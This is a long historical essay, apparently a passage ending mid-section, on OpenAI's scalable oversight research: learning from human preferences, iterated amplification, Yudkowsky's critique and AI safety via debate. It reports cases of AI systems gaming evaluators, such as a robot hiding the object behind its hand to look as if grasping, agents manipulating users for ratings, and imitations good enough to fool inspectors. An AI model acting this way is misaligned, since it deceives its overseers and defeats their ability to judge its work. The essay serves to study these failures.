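# Scalable oversight as the organizing bet of OpenAI's safety team, 2017–2020

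## Learning from human judgment and where it stops working, 2016–2017

Scalable oversight means methods for correctly supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard, too large or too numerous for people to judge unaided. Between 2017 and 2020 it was the organizing idea of a group of safety researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Beth Barnes. In *Writeup*, an account of the team's research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist earns nothing extra for being right when the layperson cannot tell, so the layperson should expect lazy and incorrect answers that look good. They argued that a reward based on human evaluations would fail in the same way for an AI system with superhuman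 knowledge of physics, even if it worked well for existing systems.

### Signals, rewards and two kinds of alignment

A machine-learning system learns what counts as good performance from a training signal, which can consist of labels, rewards or judgments. In supervised learning, the signal is a correct answer for every example. For instance, people label a large set of photographs, and the training program adjusts the system until its labels match theirs. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that consist of many actions in a row, such as a video game. The system, or agent, acts and receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) toward whatever brings a higher total. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, which improves as fast as the agent does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go this way and needed no human judge, because the rules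 of Go determine who has won.

Most things people care about have no such rules. For these, researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgments, and they use its predictions as the agent's reward. They call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system a training objective that rewards what people want. Rewarding a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no mess is the wrong objective, because the robot can learn to cover the camera. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system pursue the intended objective rather than another goal that scored equally well in training. A robot that encountered only paper litter in training could get a perfect score by learning to collect paper, and then fail to clean up spilled coffee.

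The physicist's contract is a problem of outer alignment, and so was most of what the OpenAI team worked on.

### What "scalable oversight" meant in 2016

Later writers trace the phrase "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Amodei was then at Google Brain; his co-authors included Christiano, then at Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper lists five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and sorts them by where the design went wrong. In some cases the designer specifies the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning leads to harm, which is close to what is now called an outer alignment failure. In others the objective is right, but the system errs because its data is poor or its model is too limited for the job. This second category is the closest to inner alignment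 failure, but it only covers cases in which a system with perfect beliefs would have behaved correctly, so it excludes a system that understands its situation well but pursues some other goal.

Scalable oversight sat between the two. The designer can evaluate the true objective, for example by asking a person, but only occasionally. In the running example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot keep asking. The ideal reward would be the user's verdict after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can supply that for every training example, so training relies on signs that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or any dirt is visible. An agent can score well on these signs without doing the work.

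Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to train agents with fewer full evaluations of their work. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance on all of them counts. It therefore has to learn which easily observed signs predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. Hiding a mess under the rug would then be a poor strategy, because it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward and leaves the agent with less to learn from. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts.

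All of this assumes that a few hours of inspection would produce the right answer. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a blog post on the paper, described the problem as one of goals "for which feedback is very expensive". The name was not settled either. The paper's abstract uses "scalable supervision", and so does a January 2017 slide in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* by Amodei (2017), who had moved to OpenAI by then.

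The meaning of "scalable oversight" then shifted from the cost of supervision to people's ability to supervise. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still treats semi-supervised learning as a first step, but holds that with artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because people will eventually be unable to tell whether the system is serving or deceiving them. A year later, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They cite the 2016 paper in their definition, and Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both papers. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists both difficulties: frequent evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex to evaluate.

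The two problems need different remedies. If good judgment is only expensive, it makes sense to collect a little and extrapolate from it, but if the judgment is wrong, extrapolation spreads the error. The older problem of expense remains. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the 2016 and 2022 definitions together and argue that the volume of AI-written code and experiments threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand.

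### Turning comparisons into a reward

In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described a way to reduce the human judgment needed for training. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score. The researchers had people judge a small fraction of it and used a reward model to score the rest, one of the approaches the 2016 paper had suggested.

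Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
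3. The reward model, a neural network, learns to fit all the answers collected so far.

A better reward model changes what the agent does, which changes the clips that people see next. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

A comparison is not yet a reward, and the step from one to the other is the mathematical core of the method. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Call the sum of those numbers R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

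P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal sums give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the person chose the first clip, the penalty is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. The penalty is small when P is high and grows steeply as P approaches zero. A tie counts half for each clip. Only the gap between the sums matters, so the rewards have no natural zero, and the researchers normalized them before passing them to the agent. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however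 wide the gap.

To reduce the number of questions people had to answer, the researchers trained three networks on different samples of the answers and sent people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In their tests, this method performed worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons per game had mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, they beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's real score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, they never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each learning curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks deserve little weight.

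The saving in human effort is the firmer result. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a whole experiment. They saw less than 1% of the agents' behaviour; *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's companion post (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), put the share at around 0.1%. For an Atari game, labour cost an estimated $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost $25, so there was little left to gain by asking fewer questions.

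The method is meant for goals that have no score, so reproducing known scores was only a check. The showpiece was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and judged the result "a lot less elegant". This is a demonstration more than a measurement, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the evidence is a pair of videos. Still, it shows that the method is useful for behaviors that almost anyone can recognize but few people could write down as a formula or steer the robot through.

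### The hand in front of the camera

The same work produced two failures that look alike but have different causes. In one, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent reached situations on which nobody had given feedback, and the reward model overrated them. The reward model had mispredicted human judgments, and the remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training.

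Asking for more comparisons would not have helped in the other case, which appears in OpenAI's post but not in the paper. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared on the evaluator's screen to be holding it. Even a reward model that predicted the evaluators' approval perfectly would have rewarded the agent for this, though it never touched the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced both the model's prediction and the agent's behavior.

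The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. They could do this because someone had seen what went wrong and knew what the evaluators were missing. Grasping is easy to judge in person, yet a flat image was enough to make the evaluators' feedback unreliable. With a proof, a large program or an economic forecast, the person overseeing the work may have no better way to view it. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

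### Tasks with no signal at all

The team's *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. The easiest are tasks that people can demonstrate, such as classifying an image, where a system can imitate them. Other tasks are harder because people cannot perform them, but people can still judge the result, as with the backflip. In still harder tasks, people cannot judge an answer even when it comes with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to notice.

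Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, drew up a table of the same territory, sorted by where the training signal comes from:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

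A program can compute an algorithmic signal, such as the result of a game of Go. A human signal comes from people who demonstrate the task or judge the performance. By their account, most machine learning used labels from people or rewards from a script, and reinforcement learning from human judgment, the subject of the 2017 paper, was only beginning. They knew of no general method for the "beyond human" column.

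Their examples for that column are economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these things or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a machine does them. Results do eventually show how well it did, for instance in several years of growth figures, but far too slowly to train on. In practice, developers pick a short-term proxy. Reported user satisfaction, for example, is easy to measure and correlates with long-term benefit to society, up to a point. An agent that pushes hard on it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is the same failure as in the example of the hand in front of the camera, except that the public is now the evaluator.

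The table shows a limit on usefulness as well as safety, since without a training signal nobody can train a system to do such tasks much better than a person does. This limit applies to the 2017 method because a reward model can extend human judgments to more cases but cannot supply a judgment that no human can make. The team's first proposal for producing such judgments, iterated amplification, was to build them up from answers to easier questions.

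## Iterated amplification and its first experiments, 2018

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with help from copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the improved model. Christiano developed the idea in essays before OpenAI tried it on a neural network. His *Capability amplification* (2019), a repost of one of these essays, gives an example in which a question-answering system cannot tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to quantify solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre of water. The system can answer these questions, giving 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person can conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble.

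Christiano called the system A and the combination of person and system A⁺. Once a new system has learned to give A⁺'s answers directly, the person can repeat the process with that system as a better assistant. A procedure that turns any given system into a slightly better one is enough, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

In *alba*, the code for an early version of the scheme, Christiano called it "theoretical" and warned of "deal-breaking problems". In *Capability amplification* he thought the problem an unlikely fit for machine-learning researchers and recommended it to people with a philosophical focus. He was more hopeful by October 2017, when *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a Go program that had learned from scratch. A day later he argued that the program's training loop was a proof of concept for amplification. The scheme is also called iterated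 distillation and amplification, a name from a summary by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Distillation is the step in which the new system learns to give the combination's answers. *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018) recommended Cotra's summary to readers of the forum LessWrong.

### An imagined tree of people

In January 2016 Christiano had already named what this process would reach if it continued forever. He called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the thought experiment, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end.

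Let ∅ be a system that never answers anything. Then ∅⁺ is a person working alone, and ∅⁺⁺ is a person who can put questions to people working alone. Each further plus sign adds a level to this tree of people. If everyone asks ten questions, a tree of six levels has 111,111 people in it. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what the person would conclude with unlimited help and time to think. He did not intend anyone to run it, which would be impossible.

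Because the definition refers to itself, more than one set of answers may satisfy it. A reader of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of the 2016 essay, objected that many sets might, some of them weird. In the extreme case where Hugh always passes his question to the machine and repeats its answer, any set of answers would satisfy the definition. Building the tree from the bottom avoids this problem, because the people on the lowest level have no machine to ask.

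A practical version replaces the perfect copies with a trained model's predictions. Such a system cannot be more capable than the model making the predictions, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable. He was more optimistic about using reinforcement learning to train the model to maximize the approval of a person who has the model's help. The version OpenAI tested in 2018 used prediction.

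### The training loop

In their October 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of an agent X. Given a question Q, H thinks of a useful subquestion and X answers it. H and X repeat this a fixed number of times, and then H answers Q using X's answers.

If a person had to do this for every training example, the cost would be prohibitive. The researchers therefore train another model, the human predictor H', to imitate H. It learns only to choose subquestions and combine the answers, so they expected it to need far less data than X. Four processes run in parallel:

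1. The program draws a question, Amplify^H(X) answers it, and the program records each subquestion H asks and the answer H finally gives.
2. H' learns from these records to predict H's decisions.
3. The program draws many more questions and has Amplify^H'(X) answer them, with no person involved. It stores each question with its answer.
4. X learns from the stored pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to give the answer directly.

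H takes part only in the first process, but must continue even after H' has learned the basics, because X's answers change as X improves and H' has to predict how H would respond to the new ones.

At first X answers at random, so its answers to H's subquestions are nonsense. But H can answer the easiest questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those too. Each improvement in X also improves Amplify^H(X), so the target X is trained to match keeps changing and stays modestly ahead of X. To steady the target, the researchers generated answers with an average of X over roughly the last 1,000 training batches instead of its latest version.

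### An example: thirteen shuffles

One of the paper's tasks uses a permutation σ, a fixed rule for rearranging up to 64 items. The question is where an item x ends up after the rule has acted k times, which mathematicians write as σᵏ(x). H splits such questions by halving k:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Thirteen is twice six plus one, so σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). H asks X for σ⁶(x) and receives y, then asks X for σ⁶(y) and receives z. The last step, σ(z), is what the researchers call a primitive question, which the program looks up and always answers correctly.

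H doesn't break a question down any further than this. X has to answer σ⁶(x) from what it learned on other training questions, in which H split σ⁶(x) into σ³(σ³(x)). H splits σ³(x) into σ(σ(σ(x))), which takes three look-ups and no help from X. X therefore learns squares and cubes first, then powers from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

Errors can build up. If X were right about σ⁶ 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, both answers that H needs for σ¹³ would be right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, but in this task the lower levels became accurate enough for the higher ones to become accurate too.

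Once trained, X answers directly, without subquestions, and its internal procedure need not resemble H's. For example, suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. Every item returns to its place after five steps, so thirteen steps have the same effect as three, and item 1 ends up at 2. A network could learn to use such a pattern even though H never mentioned it. The researchers considered it important that X could depart from H's procedure, because solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

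### The difference from AlphaZero

The loop closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In those systems, a network suggests moves, a search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, and the network learns to propose the moves the search selected. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. In amplification, the person with several copies of X takes the place of the search.

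The search, however, has an external objective, which is to win the game. Amplification's standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results, which for most real questions involves value judgments as well as facts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the paper, describes expert iteration as reinforcing a training signal that already exists and amplification as building one from scratch. Amplification can therefore be used where no score exists, but if H combines answers in a systematically wrong way, nothing in the loop will correct the mistake. Debate, the team's other proposal, has a similar recursive structure, except that a debater with an answer to defend also answers the subquestions.

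### Five toy tasks

The researchers tried the method on five problems for which exact algorithms exist, and wrote a short program to act as H in each.

| Task | What X has to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where an item lands after up to 63 shuffles | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
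| Union find | The label belonging to the group that a point is in | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

Only X was given the whole problem, such as all 128 links in a network of 64 points. H and H' worked from questions, answers and look-ups. The set-up imitates the situation of a person who must answer questions about a hundred-page design document but can read only small parts of it. Training started with problems of size 8, and the size was increased towards 64 whenever X reached 85% accuracy.

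Some tasks split less neatly than the permutation task. In the shortest-path task, H has to find a good first step from one point towards another. It gets a suggestion from X, compares it with another suggestion or a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever appears closer to the destination. Early in training, X's suggestions and distance estimates are both poor, so progress depends on many small improvements that build on each other.

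For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer for X took 3 to 10 calls to both X and H', and X then trained on that answer about ten times. The aim was to match supervised learning, since X trained without access to the correct answers.

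The supervised network needed tens of millions of examples, compared with the thousands of calls to H in the table. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an example is a finished answer, whereas H supplies the steps for reaching one. X also still had to train on a great many answers generated by Amplify^H'(X). The method reduces the expert's work, which is what matters if the expert is a person. Christiano and colleagues expected this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than solving it without that help. They also expected far higher numbers there, since imitating how a person splits questions might take a high-quality language model.

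The experiments could not test the human part of the scheme. The hand-written programs split every question correctly, and the researchers wrote that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI said that using people would have introduced complications and that it planned to do so later. Its work on summarizing whole books eventually used human judgments in a recursive procedure of this kind.

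The toy tasks also made it easier to choose training questions. X has to practise on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, as well as on the questions people care about. For permutations, the researchers could choose a range of powers that covered all the subquestions, but somebody would have to work out the equivalent range for a subject like economic policy.

### Do hard questions come apart?

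Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the agent X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues defended this assumption with the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and results take ten years to come in. With amplification, the person could ask copies of X which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each.

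Each of these questions can be split into smaller ones. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of passengers a design serves badly, how many people will travel and how often the system will break down. Cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and someone has to decide how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The person has to make value judgments to combine the answers, and the researchers hoped X would learn these judgments along with the skills.

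Organizations of people divide work this way well enough to outperform individuals in many fields, and the researchers argued that copies of X would find it easier because they have no office politics or conflicting incentives and can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. The collaboration can also be very inefficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

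However, a small gain at each round does not guarantee that the process will reach a given level of capability, since the gains may shrink to nothing. Christiano had made this point precise in *Capability amplification* with the idea of an obstruction. An obstruction exists if all the systems one could build can be divided into a weaker group and a stronger group, such that no system in the weaker group, even after amplification, is as good as any system in the stronger group. A process that starts in the weaker group will then never reach the stronger one, however many rounds it runs.

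His own candidate for a task beyond such a line was writing a very good textbook on general relativity. Each person in the tree works for one day and has never encountered calculus. Possibly nobody can understand relativity in a day from that starting point. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people who together write sentences that explain the theory correctly, even though none of them grasps it. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

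### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this kind of problem was fatal. He wrote a critique in March 2018, and MIRI (2018) published it that May, five months before the paper appeared, with Christiano's replies inserted.

Yudkowsky argued that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He compared the scheme to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese. The man could not use the room to order his favourite dish, because he does not know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky saw the same danger in what he called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", made up of people who each live for a day and pass messages along without seeing the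 whole. Even if they were all decent, they could not steer a plan that none of them understood.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. If each worker started the day knowing arithmetic and could get only as far as algebra by evening, he could not see how any number of them would invent the technique, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program. In that case, the program's goals would matter rather than the workers'.

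Christiano replied that he was not relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures in a system. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that added ability but not the pressures, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimization, in which case amplification would have failed. He saw the disagreement as being about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. The non-profit Ought later tested decomposition with people.

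The 2018 paper does little to settle the matter. Its programs split each question by a rule already known to work, and every chain of subquestions ended in a look-up, so answering the questions never required more understanding than the programmer already had.

A prize contest that spring revealed a related weakness. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One proposed safeguard was to show each worker so little of any input that nobody could manipulate that worker. A commenter, eric_langlois, won $3,000 for pointing out that many simple workers can together form a general-purpose computer. A hostile input could then act as a program for the whole system to run, even though no single worker saw anything suspicious. Wei Dai won the largest award, $5,000, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly,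 a disposition to accept correction and leave people in control) in small pieces.

Yudkowsky's other main objection concerned errors in imitation. The scheme attracted him because it copied people instead of maximizing their approval. A developer who rewards a program for solving Rubik's Cubes can check that it solves them, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. The safety of an imperfect copy would depend on how it differed from the original. A copy that was just a bit less clever would probably be safe, but one that was only good enough to fool human inspectors could hide anything they couldn't detect. The next round would then produce an imperfect imitation of a group of these imperfect copies.

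He also thought that near-perfect imitation was harder than it sounds. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar can tell the difference is harder than beating him. By this reasoning, a system that could imitate people closely enough would already be dangerously intelligent, and someone would have to align it before amplification could begin.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He was counting on two other tools. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer, itself produced by amplification, would examine the weaker agent's reasoning and detect harmful side effects. The second was a set of techniques that would search for situations in which the agent might behave badly, or show that there were none. With these tools, imperfect copies could make many mistakes without working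 towards a harmful goal. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. His answer to compounding errors therefore relied on work outside amplification, on inner alignment and on interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally.

The paper's evidence on this point is weak. Accuracy held up over five levels of recursion in the permutation task, but the errors were ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers, whereas Yudkowsky worried about what a capable system might insert on purpose. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would use Amplify^H(X) to define a reward for X to maximize, which would give up the feature Yudkowsky liked best.

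The two men were closer on how much slowdown was acceptable. One way to get trustworthy predictions was to train a million different predictors and weed out the unfaithful ones, but both regarded a millionfold slowdown as unacceptable. Christiano had since become pessimistic about that method, and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless against competitors who skipped the precautions. The paper's doubling of computation is well within his limit, but it includes none of the oversight he considered necessary.

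Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned system unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because so few people had ideas that addressed any part of the problem directly. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real. He thought other approaches, including MIRI's research on the mathematical foundations of agents, would face them too, and that it was better to confront them directly.

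## Debate between AI systems before a human judge, 2018

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Each system's opponent is responsible for exposing its bad answers, whereas iterated amplification relies on a person to think of the subquestions that would expose them. Irving and colleagues published the proposal in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper, although Irving had come to it by thinking about amplification.

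In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described how he arrived at the idea of debate. He had imagined training one module to answer questions, another to explain the answers, and another to explain the explanations, with no obvious end. After DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo came out, he saw that if the second module looked for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in the second's criticisms, the series became a two-player game. Machine learning was turning out to be very good at such games.

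### The rules and the central claim

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Agents choose what to argue for, so the rules never force them to defend a falsehood. After training, an agent can give its opening answer without a debate. A reward model can replace the human judge in most of the training debates if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

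The proposal depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They considered it an empirical question whether this is true in any given setting. If it is, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because a good opponent will punish anything else. They hoped that agents would learn this strategy through self-play and would be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures.

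"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop, since a judge could feel sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

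The exchange leaves out most of what matters about the two places, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is still evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because either would have taken a better branch if one existed. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about who is stronger, even without understanding the moves.

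For this to work, the debaters have to stick to their claims. If Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater who refutes one of an opponent's points also wins, even if the opponent made several. These rules are harsher than those of ordinary debating, and judges may find them unintuitive.

A reader in the forum thread on Irving and colleagues' paper doubted that the example was realistic, because a strong debater would not bring up the passport if it knew the reply its opponent could give. Irving admitted that he did not have a satisfying picture of a debate between near-optimal players either.

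### From P to PSPACE

The theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the problems get larger. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is impractical.

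The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Filling in a very large sudoku may take far too long, for example, but checking a finished one is quick.

Some questions have no short proof of this kind. Proving that White has a winning move in a board game requires showing that every reply by Black fails, so naming the move isn't enough. Questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y…" belong to a class called Σ₂P. Further alternation between "there is" and "for every" gives higher classes, and together these classes form the polynomial hierarchy.

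PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a program can erase and reuse memory, it can search an exponentially large tree while storing only one branch at a time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has even proved that it is larger than P.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and asked what it could settle with more and more help:

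| Statements before H decides | H answers "yes" if | Class | Matching form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question itself | P | Supervised learning |
| One | some x makes H accept | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | some x makes H accept whatever y the opponent says | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | the first player can win an n-round game | Level n of the hierarchy | n-round games |
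| A number that grows polynomially with the question | the first player can win a long game | PSPACE | Debate |

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

For example, suppose a program uses little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for the judge to run, and Alice claims to know what the memory contains at the end. She must also say what it contained halfway through. If her final claim is false, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 100 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because one program with modest memory could play through every possible debate, one at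 a time, and work out who wins.

The OpenAI team contributed a way to read existing mathematics as a training method. The proof takes its main step from a textbook, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a limited verifier to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

### Counting primes by halves

The paper also uses the halving trick to count prime numbers. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

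Alice has to divide her claimed seven primes between the two halves of the range. She says four are from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice divides her three into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges 9 to 12, where the only prime is 11. Alice says there is one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12, and Bob challenges 9 to 10. She now has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and picks 9. The judge works out that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses.

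Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves a false count in at least one half. If she had said six at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The judge did four additions and checked one number. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number for primality.

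The debaters have a much harder job, because Alice needs the true counts to answer honestly and Bob needs them to know which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. The theorem does not account for these steps because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. It does not cover debaters who cannot find optimal moves, a gap that became the team's main difficulty in 2020. The researchers called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the theorem as a sign that the judge's limits need not cap what a system can learn to do.

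Later work under the same assumption further reduced the judge's share of the work. In a proof from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out the judge's whole computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. If the judge's rules fit into a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob means and three give that gate's output and two inputs.

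### Debating handwritten digits

In 2018, no language model could debate well enough to be worth judging, and few AI systems outperformed people on questions a person might want to ask. The researchers therefore gave the debaters an advantage over the judge in information rather than ability. They used MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed.

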